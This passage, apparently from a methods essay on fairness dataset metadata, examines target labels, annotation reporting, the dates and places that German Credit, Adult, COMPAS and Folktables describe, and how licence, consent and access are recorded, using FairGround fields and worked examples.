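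The label also contains a processing error. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica applied a two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. People screened too late for a full two years of follow-up were therefore included only if they had been arrested again. Barenstein estimates that the two-year file has over 40% more recidivists than it should, and that applying the cutoff to everyone lowers the recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

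The extra recidivists affect some measures more than others. They hardly change the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who were not re-arrested, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only from those who were. Barenstein found that they do change the predictive values, such as the share of people rated high-risk who go on to be arrested again. They also inflate any base rate computed from the file. A record should therefore name the target "re-arrest within two years", describe the missing cutoff in `notes_public`, and state whether the processing code corrects it. It should also note that the data do not clearly show who was in jail before trial, because people in custody have little opportunity to be arrested again, which makes their label hard to interpret.

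### German Credit: who judged the risk

The German Credit label was taken from repayment records after the loans were granted. Both *FairRF* and *FETA* describe the target as good or bad credit risk, which sounds like an expert's assessment of each applicant. The bank's judgement only determined who got a loan, and so who is in the file.

A good borrower is one who paid every instalment on time, so somebody who paid one late and then cleared the loan falls in the same class as somebody who stopped paying. People whom the bank refused have no label, so the data can't show whether it was right to refuse them. If the bank held one group to a stricter standard, that group's borrowers in the file would tend to be unusually safe, and the discrimination could lead a model to treat the group as a good risk. There's no evidence either way on whether the bank did so. The compilers also oversampled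 bad loans to balance the classes, so the base rate of bad loans is higher in the file than at the bank.

### Labels made by annotators

The labels in these three tables come from surveys, police records and bank records. People usually label photographs and text by looking at each item, so the metadata record needs more fields. Fabris and colleagues quote the whole labelling description for the face dataset Multi-task Facial Landmark: "The ground truths of the related tasks are labeled manually". The RAI fields in Croissant provide for a fuller description.

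| What to record | Croissant property | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | `rai:dataAnnotationProtocol` | Who labelled, what they had to decide, their instructions and training |
| Platform | `rai:dataAnnotationPlatform` | The crowdsourcing site or labelling software |
| Labels per item | `rai:annotationsPerItem` | How many people labelled each item |
| Agreement | `rai:dataAnnotationAnalysis` | The measure, its value, and how several labels became one |
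| Demographics | `rai:annotatorDemographics` | Background that could affect the judgements |

The number of labels per item means little without the rule for combining them. Suppose three people each judge whether 100 online comments are toxic. Ten comments get three votes, 15 get two, 25 get one, and 50 get none. If one vote is enough, 50 comments are labelled toxic. Requiring a majority reduces that to 25, and requiring a unanimous vote reduces it to 10. The choice of rule changes the base rate, as the choice of income threshold does in Adult.

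The metadata should name the measure of agreement between annotators, because a plain percentage can mislead when one label is rare. If two people each mark five comments out of 100 as toxic but never choose the same one, they still agree on 90% of the comments. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, corrects for chance by subtracting the ratio of observed to expected disagreement from 1. Here the observed disagreement is 0.10 and the expected disagreement is about 0.095, so alpha is about −0.05, which is no better than guessing.

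*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often researchers reported such details for 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from the main natural language processing conferences between 2018 and 2025. A language model extracted the information, and it agreed with a carefully checked sample about as well as human readers agreed with one another. Researchers reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks, the annotators' expertise for 86.5% and the number of items for 86.0%. But they released usable guidelines for only 34.1%, and reported annotators' language proficiency for 24.0% and their training for 18.7%. They also often left out agreement values, pay and demographics. Reporting across the field may be slightly worse, because the search favoured papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract.

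Fairness research doesn't seem to be better documented than other work. Papers on subjective and social language, such as hate speech and bias, showed no systematic advantage overall, though annotators' backgrounds matter most there. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that people's demographics affect what they judge offensive, and that their social and political attitudes affect what they label as sexist. They recommend reporting such details for this kind of task, but caution against collecting sensitive personal data about annotators when it is unnecessary or unsafe.

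*Annotation Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications* (Lupșa, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found similar gaps in a smaller study of the most prominent datasets in highly cited NeurIPS papers. Among the datasets to which each question applied, 48% had no information on annotator training, 43% had none on agreement between annotators, and 35% had none on the threshold for settling a label. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for language research because the samples and coding rules differ, but annotator training is among the least documented items in both.

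### When the items don't match the purpose

A dataset can fail to measure what its creators intended even if an annotator fills in every one of these fields correctly. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined four benchmarks for stereotyping in language technology. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test language models, and WinoBias and Winogender test whether software links pronouns to the right person. All four use pairs of contrasting sentences, and researchers compare how a system treats each sentence in a pair. The paper found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear account of what they were meant to measure, and that the pairs contained many ambiguities and unstated assumptions.

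In an invented example, a benchmark for harmful stereotypes about nationality contains the pair "Norwegians love salmon" and "Bolivians love salmon". A model that assigns the first sentence a higher probability may only have learned that Norway exports a lot of fish. Neither sentence harms anyone, but the benchmark would count that difference as a stereotype.

A `purpose_basis` of `stated` is not evidence that the data serve the purpose. Checking this requires reading the items. Two people could each read the same random sample of 50, mark the ones that don't fit the stated purpose, and enter the result in `notes_public` with the sample size and their rate of agreement. This takes an afternoon and would catch the salmon item.

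### Can anyone audit free text?

A critic might object that much of this belongs in prose, which nobody can audit. A program can count the records that have a licence but not those that have a convincing account of their labels. Two annotators will also describe the same dataset differently, and nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or only chose different words.

Some evidence supports the objection. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) had people check metadata that a language model had extracted from 102 dataset papers, with at least three ratings for each field. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which resembles alpha but works better when nearly all the ratings are the same. Agreement was 0.96 on whether a dataset is still being updated, which is a constrained field, but only 0.45 on the analysis of annotations and 0.46 on the preprocessing protocol.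 The raters were judging a draft rather than writing their own descriptions, so independent authors would probably differ more.

However, the lowest agreement score that Arda and colleagues reported, −0.09, was for a short field, the dataset's publisher. Some raters took "publisher" to mean the site that hosts the data, others the venue that published the paper, and others the authors' institution. Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave their annotators lists of permitted values. Agreement exceeded 0.8 on clearly defined items such as pay, but was lower on expertise and on whether the guidelines were usable, because the papers were vague and annotators had to interpret them. Even when answers are short, annotators evidently need a clear definition and a source that contains the answer.

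Fixed values leave out the reasons for a choice. For Adult, a controlled field could hold "$30,000" for *FETA* and "$50,000" for the other papers, and a program could use it to separate the two groups of results perfectly. But the field would not record that *FETA* chose $30,000 because unfairness looked worst at that threshold, which a reader needs to know before treating the result as typical.

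A sensible design records each judgement as a fixed value that a program can count, with a sentence giving the reason and a short quotation from the source. An auditor can then count the values across all records and check in a small sample whether the quotations support them. If free text has no quotation, the auditor has to repeat the research to check it.

### The purpose and target fields for German Credit

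The table applies this to the original and corrected files. The original has no column names, so the record gives the target's position.

| Field | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To study computer-assisted credit decisions at a regional bank | Same data, with repaired codes |
| `purpose_basis` | `reported` (Fabris and colleagues) | `stated` (Grömping's report) |
| Features | 20 columns on finances, credit history and personal situation | Same |
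| Labelling procedure | Bank repayment records; covers approved borrowers only; bad loans oversampled | Same |
| Envisioned task | Predict whether a borrower pays every instalment on time | Same |
| `domain_class_main` | finance | finance |
| `domain_freetext` | credit scoring | credit scoring |
| `typical_col_target` | Column 21 | `kredit` |
| `target_lvl_good` | 1 | 1 |
| `target_lvl_bad` | 2 | 0 |
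| Annotation fields | n/a | n/a |

The annotation fields are "n/a" rather than a question mark because nobody labelled these loans by hand. The two rows of target values show that bad loans have the higher number in the original file, while good loans have it in the corrected file. Code that treats the higher value as favourable will work on the corrected file but will reverse every result on the original without raising an error.

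## Recording the years and places the data describe

German Credit's target column records whether a borrower kept up the instalments on a loan. How relevant that is to lending today depends on when and where the person borrowed. FairGround has two fields for time, `years_data` and `year_last_updated`, and two for place, `country` and `continent`. These fields are easy to get wrong because any dataset has several dates and places attached to it, and those at the top of a download page are usually the least useful.

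### Five dates

Simson and colleagues define `years_data` as the timespan covered in the data, meaning the "social realities" it captures. To fill it in, an annotator has to work out when the things recorded in the columns happened to the people in the rows. The other four dates are often easier to find.

| Date | What it records |
|---|---|
| Years described | When the events in the rows happened |
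| Collection period | When somebody gathered the information |
| Labelling date | When somebody fixed the value of the target |
| Release | When other people could first get the file |
| Last update | When somebody last changed the file |

When a survey asks people whether they have a job this week, the data describe the period in which they were collected. In other datasets, the two periods can be decades apart. A standard datasheet question, which Ding and colleagues answered for Folktables, asks whether the data were collected in the same period as the content was created, and gives a recent crawl of old news articles as an example of a mismatch. Suppose a team downloads newspapers from the 1950s in 2025, and in 2026 asks people to mark sexist passages. The articles describe the 1950s, but the labels reflect what readers found sexist in 2026.

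FairGround has no fields for the collection period, labelling date or release date. Anyone who needs them could add `years_collected`, `year_labelled` and `year_released`. The collection period is the hardest to find because papers rarely state it.

### Dating German Credit

Fabris and colleagues date the loans to 1973–1975. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for the corrected file, which accompanies Grömping's report, gives the same years. So does *South German Credit Data*, which cites UCI. All three probably got the dates from Grömping, directly or indirectly, so they count as one confirmation.

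The data fit the date. Amounts are in Deutschmarks, and the UCI page notes in its description of the telephone column that the data come from the 1970s. Percentages in the University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, a German-language guide to a teaching version of the file, imply that only 404 of the 1,000 borrowers had a telephone in their own name, which would be very odd in recent data.

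However, 1973–1975 covers only part of what the rows describe. If the bank granted the loans in those years, the target describes what happened afterwards. According to the Hamburg guide, 230 of the loans ran for more than two years, and a three-year loan granted in December 1975 would have ended in December 1978. The entry should therefore read "1973–1975 (loans granted)", with a note that repayments continued into the later 1970s.

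Nobody seems to have published the collection period, but it can be narrowed down. The Munich data archive's description, which the guide reproduces, contains no years, but it calls the people in the file *former* borrowers. Fourteen of their loans were for more than 54 months, and even one granted on the first day of 1973 would have run until July 1977, unless the borrower settled early. The variables also appear in a statistics textbook from 1984. The sample therefore probably dates from between about 1977 and 1984, and the record should mark that range as inferred.

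### Dating Adult and COMPAS

UCI's documentation for Adult gives the source as the "1994 Census database", which is misleading because the United States holds its census only in years ending in zero. Ding and colleagues traced the data to the Current Population Survey. They started from the documentation of a related dataset and searched more than 400 candidate variables for ones that matched Adult's columns row by row. Thirteen of the 15 columns matched exactly. Country of birth matched once they treated Russia and Guyana as "unknown". Only `fnlwgt`, a survey weight, had no exact match.

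The survey took place in March 1994, but its annual supplement asks about income in the previous calendar year. Adult therefore combines a person's job and age in March 1994 with their income in 1993. For most purposes "1994" is close enough, but inflation adjustments to the $50,000 threshold should start from 1993.

Fabris and colleagues date COMPAS to 2013–2014 in one place and 2013–2016 in another, and both are right. Defendants received their risk scores in 2013 and 2014, and the data record their re-arrests until 2016. Their criminal histories go back further. The missing cutoff that Barenstein found came from a confusion about dates.

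| Date | German Credit | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years described | 1973–1975 (loans granted), repayments later | 1993 (income), March 1994 (the rest) | 2013–2014 (scores), to 2016 (re-arrests) |
| Collection period | About 1977–1984 (inferred) | March 1994 | By 2016, from county and state records |
| Labelling date | When each loan ended | 1994–1996, when the creators split incomes at $50,000 | By 2016 |
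| Release | 1994 at UCI | 1996 | May 2016 |
| Last update | 1994 (original), 2019 (corrected) | 1996 | ? |

### When a recent date misleads

*German-Credit-Data* (2022), an entry in the MaRDI portal, a German catalogue of mathematical research data, describes a copy uploaded to OpenML on 24 March 2022. Folktables came out in August 2021 and describes Americans in 2014–2018. A list sorted by these dates, newest first, would therefore put the German data, which describe a thousand borrowers from the 1970s, above Folktables. Various archives also have entries for the German data dated 1994, 2019, 2020 and 2024.

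The year in a citation can also mislead. FairGround cites its file of street stops by New York police as a 2012 database, but the file has 8,947 rows and the police recorded more than 500,000 stops that year. The rows must come from another year or be a small selection, and the file's date column would show which. The last-update entry for the US mortgage data is "Present", but a researcher who downloaded a file three years ago has no data from after that date.

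Words such as "recent" also go out of date. In their table of limitations, Fabris and colleagues call COMPAS "recent", Adult "old" and German Credit "very old". The label for COMPAS was fair in 2022, but those defendants received their scores more than a decade ago. A record should date the data only by year, because years don't go out of date.

`year_last_updated` helps a reader tell whether a copy could include a correction. A German Credit file last changed in 1994 can't contain the repairs from 2019. But a later date doesn't show that a copy is corrected, because many people have uploaded the uncorrected data since then.

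### Folktables, and what happens as years pass

The year a dataset describes matters little for testing a fairness method if the method behaves the same way on old and new data. Ding and colleagues built Folktables partly to find out whether fairness methods do.

The data come from the American Community Survey, which is sent to about 3.5 million US households a year, and they are required by law to answer it. The dataset has five prediction tasks. The table gives 2018 figures for the whole country, with the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer and of gradient-boosted decision trees, a strong method for tabular data.

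| Task | What a model predicts | People included | Rows | Constant guess | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Over 16, working, earning at least $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
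| ACSEmployment | In work | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Over 16, in work | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Each task has a separate dataset for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, for a total of 255 datasets per task. A researcher can therefore change the year or the state while keeping the questions the same.

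To test the effect of time, Ding and colleagues trained a model on the income task with national data from 2014 and tested it on data from each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly each year, but the demographic parity gap between white and Black people stayed almost constant. They repeated the test with the three parity methods they had applied to the rebuilt Adult data. Accuracy fell similarly with each method, and a model that reached parity on the 2014 data still had it in 2018.

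That is encouraging, but it covers only four years, when one agency asked the same questions and the economy grew steadily. It would be rash to assume it holds for the half-century since the German loans.

In a second comparison, over a longer time gap, Ding and colleagues trained the same kind of model on their rebuilt Adult data from 1994 and on ACSIncome data from 2018.

| | 1994 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
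| Rows | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, white people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

"Retiring Adult" concludes that neither more data nor 24 years of social change necessarily narrows fairness gaps between groups. I would make the claim about time more weakly, because Adult and ACSIncome come from different surveys and the $50,000 threshold stayed the same while prices rose. By 2018 it took about $85,000 to buy what $50,000 bought in 1994. About 24% of people in Adult are above the threshold, against roughly 37% in ACSIncome. Two metadata records can list the same target and country, with only the year to show that "high income" means something different in each.

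### Moving a model from state to state

The results varied more by place than by year. Ding and colleagues trained a separate model on each state's income data and applied the three methods. Altering the training data cut the demographic parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Adjusting the predictions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by close to five in others. A paper that tested either method in a single state could have reported almost any of these results, depending on the state.

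Ding and colleagues also trained models on data from one state and tested them in the other 49. Accuracy and the gap between groups could each rise or fall. A model adjusted to reach parity in its training state often lost it in others. Some of this is probably noise, since small states have few people in some groups, and the Folktables datasheet warns against generalising from them.

A related choice is whether to fit one model to the whole country or a separate model to each state. In the table, the gap is the rate of favourable predictions for white people minus the rate for Black people, in percentage points.

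| Method | National model: accuracy | National model: gap | State models: accuracy | State models: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| Altered training data | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Adjusted predictions | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

Altering the training data narrows the gap by 1.1 points when researchers do it nationally and by 2.9 points when they do it state by state, so the same method on the same people looks more than twice as effective at the state level.

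National figures can also hide local disparities. Suppose a model approves 70 of 100 white applicants and 150 of 300 Black applicants in one state, and 90 of 300 white applicants and 10 of 100 Black applicants in another. Across both states it approves 160 of 400 people in each group, but within each state the white approval rate is 20 percentage points higher. A reader who sees only "USA" in the country field would not know to check for this.

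### Four places

A record's country should be the one whose people or records the data describe. Three other places can get into the field by mistake.

The country entry records where the people in the data lived, which may not be where the dataset's creators live. For FairGround's Dutch census file, the citation is to a survey of fairness datasets by Le Quy and colleagues, and the copyright belongs to Statistics Netherlands and the Minnesota Population Center. The right entry is NLD because the people in the rows lived in the Netherlands.

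Annotators may live in yet another country, and their location can matter as much as the writer's when they judge, for example, whether a comment is offensive. German Credit also contains some human judgements. According to the University of Hamburg guide, experienced loan officers supplied the points that the Munich archive attached to each category. In a grouped version of age, borrowers of 25 or under got 1 point and those aged 60 to 64 got 5. These points reflect one bank's opinions about its customers, and anyone who treats them as a neutral scale is adopting those opinions.

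The last place to record is where someone intends to use the results. ProPublica compiled the COMPAS dataset to examine one tool in one Florida county. Researchers have since used it to support general claims about fair prediction, and a country code would not record that use.

The country entry for Adult is USA. Its native-country column lists many countries of birth, but every respondent lived in the United States when interviewed.

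### Writing the country down

FairGround's three-letter country codes come from ISO 3166-1, the international standard. A fixed list lets a program reject typing errors and group "Germany", "Deutschland" and "West Germany" under one code. Some codes are easy to get wrong. Germany is DEU, though sports broadcasts use GER. Switzerland is CHE, and Slovenia (SVN) differs from Slovakia (SVK) by one letter.

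Country codes can change when borders do. The German loans date from a time when DEU meant West Germany and East Germany had its own code, DDR. FairGround lists Nursery, a dataset about nursery-school applications, under SVN and cites it to 1989, but Slovenia was part of Yugoslavia until 1991. Using today's code is sensible because people will search for it, and a note can name the state that existed at the time.

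Locations more specific than a country go in a separate field, which FairGround lacks. ISO 3166-2 has codes for states and provinces, so the entry for COMPAS can use US-FL and add "Broward County" as text. German Credit comes from a bank in "Southern Germany", which has no code. The data archive is in Munich, but nothing shows that the bank was in Bavaria, so DE-BY would be a guess. Sources also disagree about what kind of bank it was. Fabris and colleagues call it regional, while the Munich archive calls it a *Großbank*, or major bank.

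Detailed locations can make it easier to identify the people in the data. The American Community Survey's public files give only locations coarse enough to make respondents hard to identify. A metadata record can safely name a county if the published file already does, but it should not add a location that the publisher deliberately left out.

FairGround separates country codes with semicolons when a dataset covers several countries. It lists Heart Disease as HUN;CHE;USA, with 303 rows. The UCI entry for this dataset has separate files from Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach, California, and the Cleveland file has 303 patients. FairGround's 303 rows therefore almost certainly cover only the Cleveland patients, while its country codes match the UCI entry as a whole.

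Simson and colleagues built a geographically diverse collection in which no two datasets should come from the same country, but it includes both a Folktables dataset (USA) and Heart Disease (HUN;CHE;USA). The program presumably compared the two entries as whole strings, so it kept both. Splitting the entries at the semicolons before comparing them would have caught the overlap. A record should also give the number of rows from each country, where known, since a dataset of 990 Hungarians and 10 Swiss has the same entry as one with 500 of each.

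FairGround records the location of a drug use survey with 1,885 respondents as WORLD. This isn't an ISO code, and so few people can hardly represent the world. A list of the respondents' countries would be far more useful.

For synthetic data, "n/a" suits a file that a program filled with random numbers. Artificial records that imitate the French census, for example, carry over French incomes and household sizes, so they should have the country code FRA, with a note that the individuals are invented.

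By default, pandas reads both `n/a` and `NA` as missing values when it loads a metadata table. `NA` is also the usual two-letter code for North America, so "does not apply" and "North America" both become blanks in the continent column. Setting `keep_default_na=False` when reading the file prevents this.

### Why language is a poor stand-in

The language is often the only clue to place on a text dataset's download page. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry of European tests for language models, with fields for the language, whether it is standard or dialect, and the date of the last revision. The proposed fields do not include the country or the years described.

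A dataset's language doesn't reliably show which country it describes. A German-language dataset may come from Austria, and a Portuguese one is more likely to come from Brazil than from Portugal. Translation causes worse errors. Many non-English tests are machine translations of English ones and keep the original content, so a Slovenian translation of MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, has no more questions about Slovenia than the original. Vintar and colleagues cite an analysis which found that 28% of MMLU's questions require culturally specific knowledge. Of the questions that require geographic knowledge, 84.9% concern North America or Europe.

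Vintar and colleagues propose a labelling scheme that dataset records could adopt. Each dataset gets one or more labels for how its text was produced: original, machine translation, machine translation with human revision, human translation, or full localisation, in which translators also replace examples that make no sense in the new culture. If records listed these labels beside the language, readers could at least tell when the language doesn't indicate which country the data describe.

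The codes invite confusion too. The language code `sl` means Slovenian, but the country code SL means Sierra Leone.

### Source users and target users

In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) distinguish a dataset's source users, the people whose content and judgements went into it, from its target users, the people whose needs its results should serve. Records tend to mix up the two. The source users of a medical test built from professional examination questions are the exam writers. If a hospital uses the scores to choose software for its clinicians, those clinicians are the target users, and the documentation may not mention them.

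To see how common that is, two annotators reviewed the public documentation of 16 resources (11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images). They scored each resource on six criteria, giving 0 if the information was absent, 1 if the documentation mentioned it, and 2 if a user could inspect it, for instance through a metadata field or a scoring rule. The counts in the table are converted from the published percentages.

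| Criterion | Mentioned | Inspectable |
|---|---|---|
| Source users | 16 | 16 |
| Target users or context of use | 16 | 0 |
| Annotators | 9 | 0 |
| Local conventions, such as spelling and date formats | 4 | 1 |
| How scoring treats valid alternative answers | 12 | 11 |
| Source addresses or geographic metadata | 6 | 5 |

All 16 resources made their source context inspectable, but none did so for their target context. The rubric may explain part of this difference, because a web address is easy to inspect, while it isn't obvious what would earn a statement of intended use a 2. The resources are also prominent language and image benchmarks, so the counts don't carry over directly to tables of loans and arrests. Still, the pattern fits COMPAS, whose origin is recorded down to the county office but whose suitability for any other purpose is unknown.

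Ignoring target users can change a benchmark score. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers to DROP, a reading test, and rewrote them in another valid form, such as a different date format or British spelling. The share that the official scorer accepted as exact matches fell from 100% to 33.3%. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the drop ran from 36.4 to 92.3 points, but even the low end is a large drop.

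They also measured which countries appear in the five image collections. A program searched the captions for country names, nationalities, capitals and selected cities, and assigned a caption to a country if the match was unambiguous. The United States came first in four collections, with 13.6% to 21.2% of the assigned captions. The top three countries together accounted for 26.8% to 37.6%.

Countries' shares of captions rose with their shares of world economic output, with a mean Pearson correlation of 0.78. Output share explained about 61% of the variation between countries, more than population, income per head, internet use or tourism did. In a separate comparison within WIT, a collection based on Wikipedia, the US share was 20.0% in English and 8.5% in a mix of French, German, Spanish and Japanese, but the correlation was still 0.75.

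Two features of the method limit what this means. The program assigned countries from captions, not pictures, so a photograph of a French bulldog in Ohio could count towards France. The correlation also includes only countries with at least a million people, which leaves out Iceland. In one collection, CC12M, Iceland had the largest share of assigned captions, at 10.2% against 10.0% for the United States, a result that could not be predicted from Iceland's economy. Rich countries do dominate these captions, but a single collection can have a large anomaly that only a count of that collection will find.

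### What a year or a country entitles a reader to conclude

A recorded date of 1973–1975 limits the conclusions a researcher can draw from German Credit. Its borrowers dealt with a bank decades before Germany's general anti-discrimination law of 2006, and until 1977 West German law let a married woman take a job only as far as her family duties allowed. Any link between household and repayment in the file reflects those conditions, so a researcher studying lending in 2026 needs other evidence.

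The age of the data is a reason to test a method again on newer data, but the entry doesn't show that the method will fail today. The results from 2014–2018 suggest that gaps between groups can hold steady for a few years even as accuracy declines.

A country code is weak evidence that a dataset represents the country's population. German Credit is coded DEU, but it covers only approved customers of one bank, with bad loans oversampled, so it can't support claims about Germans in general. Adult comes much closer because the Census Bureau designed its sample to represent the US population. However, Ding and colleagues point out that users have to apply the survey's weights, and a model trained on the raw rows ignores them. COMPAS is a convenience sample from one county.

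Comparisons across places and years need the most care. Suppose a method works well on German Credit and badly on Credit Card Default, which comes from Taiwan. The country might be the reason, but so might the decade, the type of credit or the way each bank chose its customers. Folktables can isolate the effect of a state or a year because nearly everything else about its survey stays the same. FairGround can't isolate the effect of a country, because nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States and most of the others differ in many ways at once.

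### The time and place fields for German Credit

Fields that FairGround lacks have an asterisk.

| Field | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| `years_data` | 1973–1975 (loans granted) | Same |
| `years_collected`* | About 1977–1984 (inferred) | Same |
| `year_labelled`* | When each loan ended (inferred) | Same |
| `year_released`* | 1994 | 2019 |
| `year_last_updated` | 1994 | 2019 |
| `country` | DEU | DEU |
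| `continent` | EU | EU |
| `region`* | Southern Germany; state unknown | Same |
| `creator_place`* | Hamburg | Berlin |
| `annotator_place`* | n/a | n/a (loan officers scored categories, not loans) |
| `intended_context`* | Credit decisions at one bank | Same |

EU here means the continent of Europe, so it also applies to Switzerland. The two files have different release dates and preparers but agree on every field about the borrowers. A program that looks for independent evidence should therefore compare `years_data`, `country` and `region` before it counts records, or it will count the same thousand borrowers twice.

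## Recording licence, consent and access

Anyone can download German Credit, and the UCI archive offers it under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets people share and adapt a work for any purpose if they credit its creator. This doesn't establish whether the bank agreed to the release or whether the borrowers knew about it. Many records have a single field for licence, consent and access, and annotators enter whatever they find. OpenML's development site has a copy of the data, *credit-g*, credited to Hofmann (2022) and labelled "Publicly available", which describes access but grants no rights.

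### Five facts, five fields

The asterisks mark fields that FairGround lacks.

| Field | What it records | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| `license` | Terms on the compiled dataset | Whoever holds the rights in the compilation |
| `underlying_rights`* | Rights in the material the compilers used | Photographers, publishers, a bank |
| `subject_consent`* | What the people in the data agreed to | Those people |
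| `access_conditions`* | What a user must do to get the file | The host |
| `status`* | Whether the data are still on offer, withdrawn or replaced | The creators or the host |

FairGround's `is_accessible` field covers one part of access, whether the public can get the file. Its value is "Manual download" when a program can't fetch the file.

The five answers vary independently. FairGround lists the New York police stops data as "All rights reserved", yet anyone can download it. Open Data LMU's file record for the Munich archive's German credit data marks the file as public but has no licence element. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (Chen, Yoshida and Takada, 2023) treats image collections built from Flickr as a separate category because the photographs may have different licences. A single licence on such a collection can't settle the rights in every picture.

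A few catalogues separate these facts. *German Credit* (Guidotti, 2021), a record in the European social data research infrastructure SoBigData, has fields for consent, personal data, scope of use, territory and sublicensing. The scope is "Any use", but users have to log in to download a file that UCI gives to everybody. The value for sublicensing is "No", which is consistent with CC BY 4.0. That licence doesn't allow sublicensing, because everyone who receives a copy gets the licence directly from the original licensor.

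The consent field in the SoBigData record is "N/A (Not appliable)". That would suit synthetic data, but these records describe real borrowers, so consent is relevant and the entry should be a question mark.

### Finding the licence and classifying it

The best-known procedure for annotating licences comes from *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit in which Mahari, Chen and colleagues worked with legal experts to trace 1,858 text datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models. The procedure's five steps work equally well for tables.

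1. Collect every licence statement about the dataset from its code repository, hosting page, paper and parent collection.
2. Look for a licence that the authors gave to the data. A licence in a repository counts only if it refers to the data, and a label on Hugging Face counts only if the dataset's creators uploaded it.
3. Name the type: a standard licence, "Custom", a request form, or "Unspecified" if the search found nothing. List every licence if there are several.
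4. Classify the licences by permitted use, attribution and share-alike (whether adapted versions must have the same terms). Where several licences apply, take the strictest value for each feature.
5. Note anything else a legal team might weigh, such as where the material came from and how widely other people already use it.

Step 4 gives these results for the standard licences in FairGround, plus one non-commercial licence for comparison.

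| Licence | Commercial use | Attribution | Share-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Yes | No | No |
| CC BY 4.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| CC BY-SA 4.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPL-3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 | No | Yes | No |

Suppose a dataset combines online comments under CC BY-NC with toxicity labels under CC BY-SA. Taking the strictest value of each term gives no commercial use, attribution required and share-alike required. A university researcher could train a model on the data, but publishing a merged and adapted table would be a problem, because share-alike would require a licence that allows commercial use and the comments' licence forbids it. The strictest-term rule is safe for deciding how to use data, but it can miss conflicts over redistributing them. It is also too strict where creators offer a choice of two licences, since a user has to follow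 only one.

The one-hot copy of German Credit shows why the second step matters. If its Apache licence came with a code repository and nobody applied it to the data, the procedure would give "Unspecified" for the copy, and the original's CC BY 4.0 terms would still apply. Both licences have the same values in the table, so confusing them is unlikely to cause a user trouble. But a user who follows only the Apache notice would credit the repository's owner and omit Hofmann.

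An annotator should therefore also record the evidence for the licence, in a separate field such as `license_evidence`*. This field should contain the wording of the grant, where it appears, who wrote it and the date of the check.

### What FairGround's licence column contains

Sorting the 44 datasets that Simson and colleagues list by their licence entry gives this picture.

| Entry | Datasets | Which ones |
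|---|---|---|
| CC BY 4.0 | 17 | All available from the UCI archive |
| CC0 | 11 | Ten from Folktables, one synthetic |
| ? | 6 | Three COMPAS files, US mortgage data, a firefighters' promotion exam, one synthetic |
| Publisher's own terms | 5 | Three US medical spending surveys, the Dutch census, New York police stops |
| CC BY-SA 4.0 | 2 | Law School |
| Apache, GPL-3.0 | 1 each | One-hot German Credit, one synthetic |
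| NA | 1 | Chicago's police list of people at risk of involvement in shootings |

A question mark in the licence field has different consequences for different datasets. The mortgage data come from a US federal agency, and US law gives the federal government no copyright in its own works. ProPublica is a private publisher, so without a licence it keeps the copyright by default in whatever is original in its COMPAS files. Fairness researchers routinely use these files nonetheless.

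A licence from ProPublica would establish only the first of the five facts. The files are public records about people who had no say in their publication, and they include defendants' names and dates of birth. `NA` for Chicago is worse than a question mark, because a reader can't tell whether it means that a licence doesn't apply or that somebody left the cell blank.

Simson and colleagues count 32 of the 44 datasets as permissively licensed and use them for collections that others can share. Their definition of "permissive" includes all Creative Commons and GNU licences. Three of the 32 have share-alike terms, which require anyone who publishes an adapted version to apply the same conditions. Software licensing specialists usually don't count such terms as permissive.

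### When did UCI license its old datasets?

More than half of those 32 datasets got their licence from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, whose *Donation Policy* applies CC BY 4.0 to every approved dataset. Donors need explicit permission to make the data public, and if someone else collected the data, that person has to agree. Donors must also remove anything that identifies individuals.

German Credit was donated on 16 November 1994, eight years before Creative Commons published its first licences. Its current label is version 4.0, which dates from November 2013, so someone must have applied it at least 19 years after the donation. The same is true of FairGround's entries for Heart Disease and Nursery, datasets that date from 1988 and 1989.

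UCI used to ask for less. It asked users who published results to mention the repository in their acknowledgements, so that others could find the same data. A list of links at Iowa State University, *dsp links*, reproduces this request with a citation from 1998. Chen and colleagues found similar "citation needed" statements on image datasets and classed them as informal licences.

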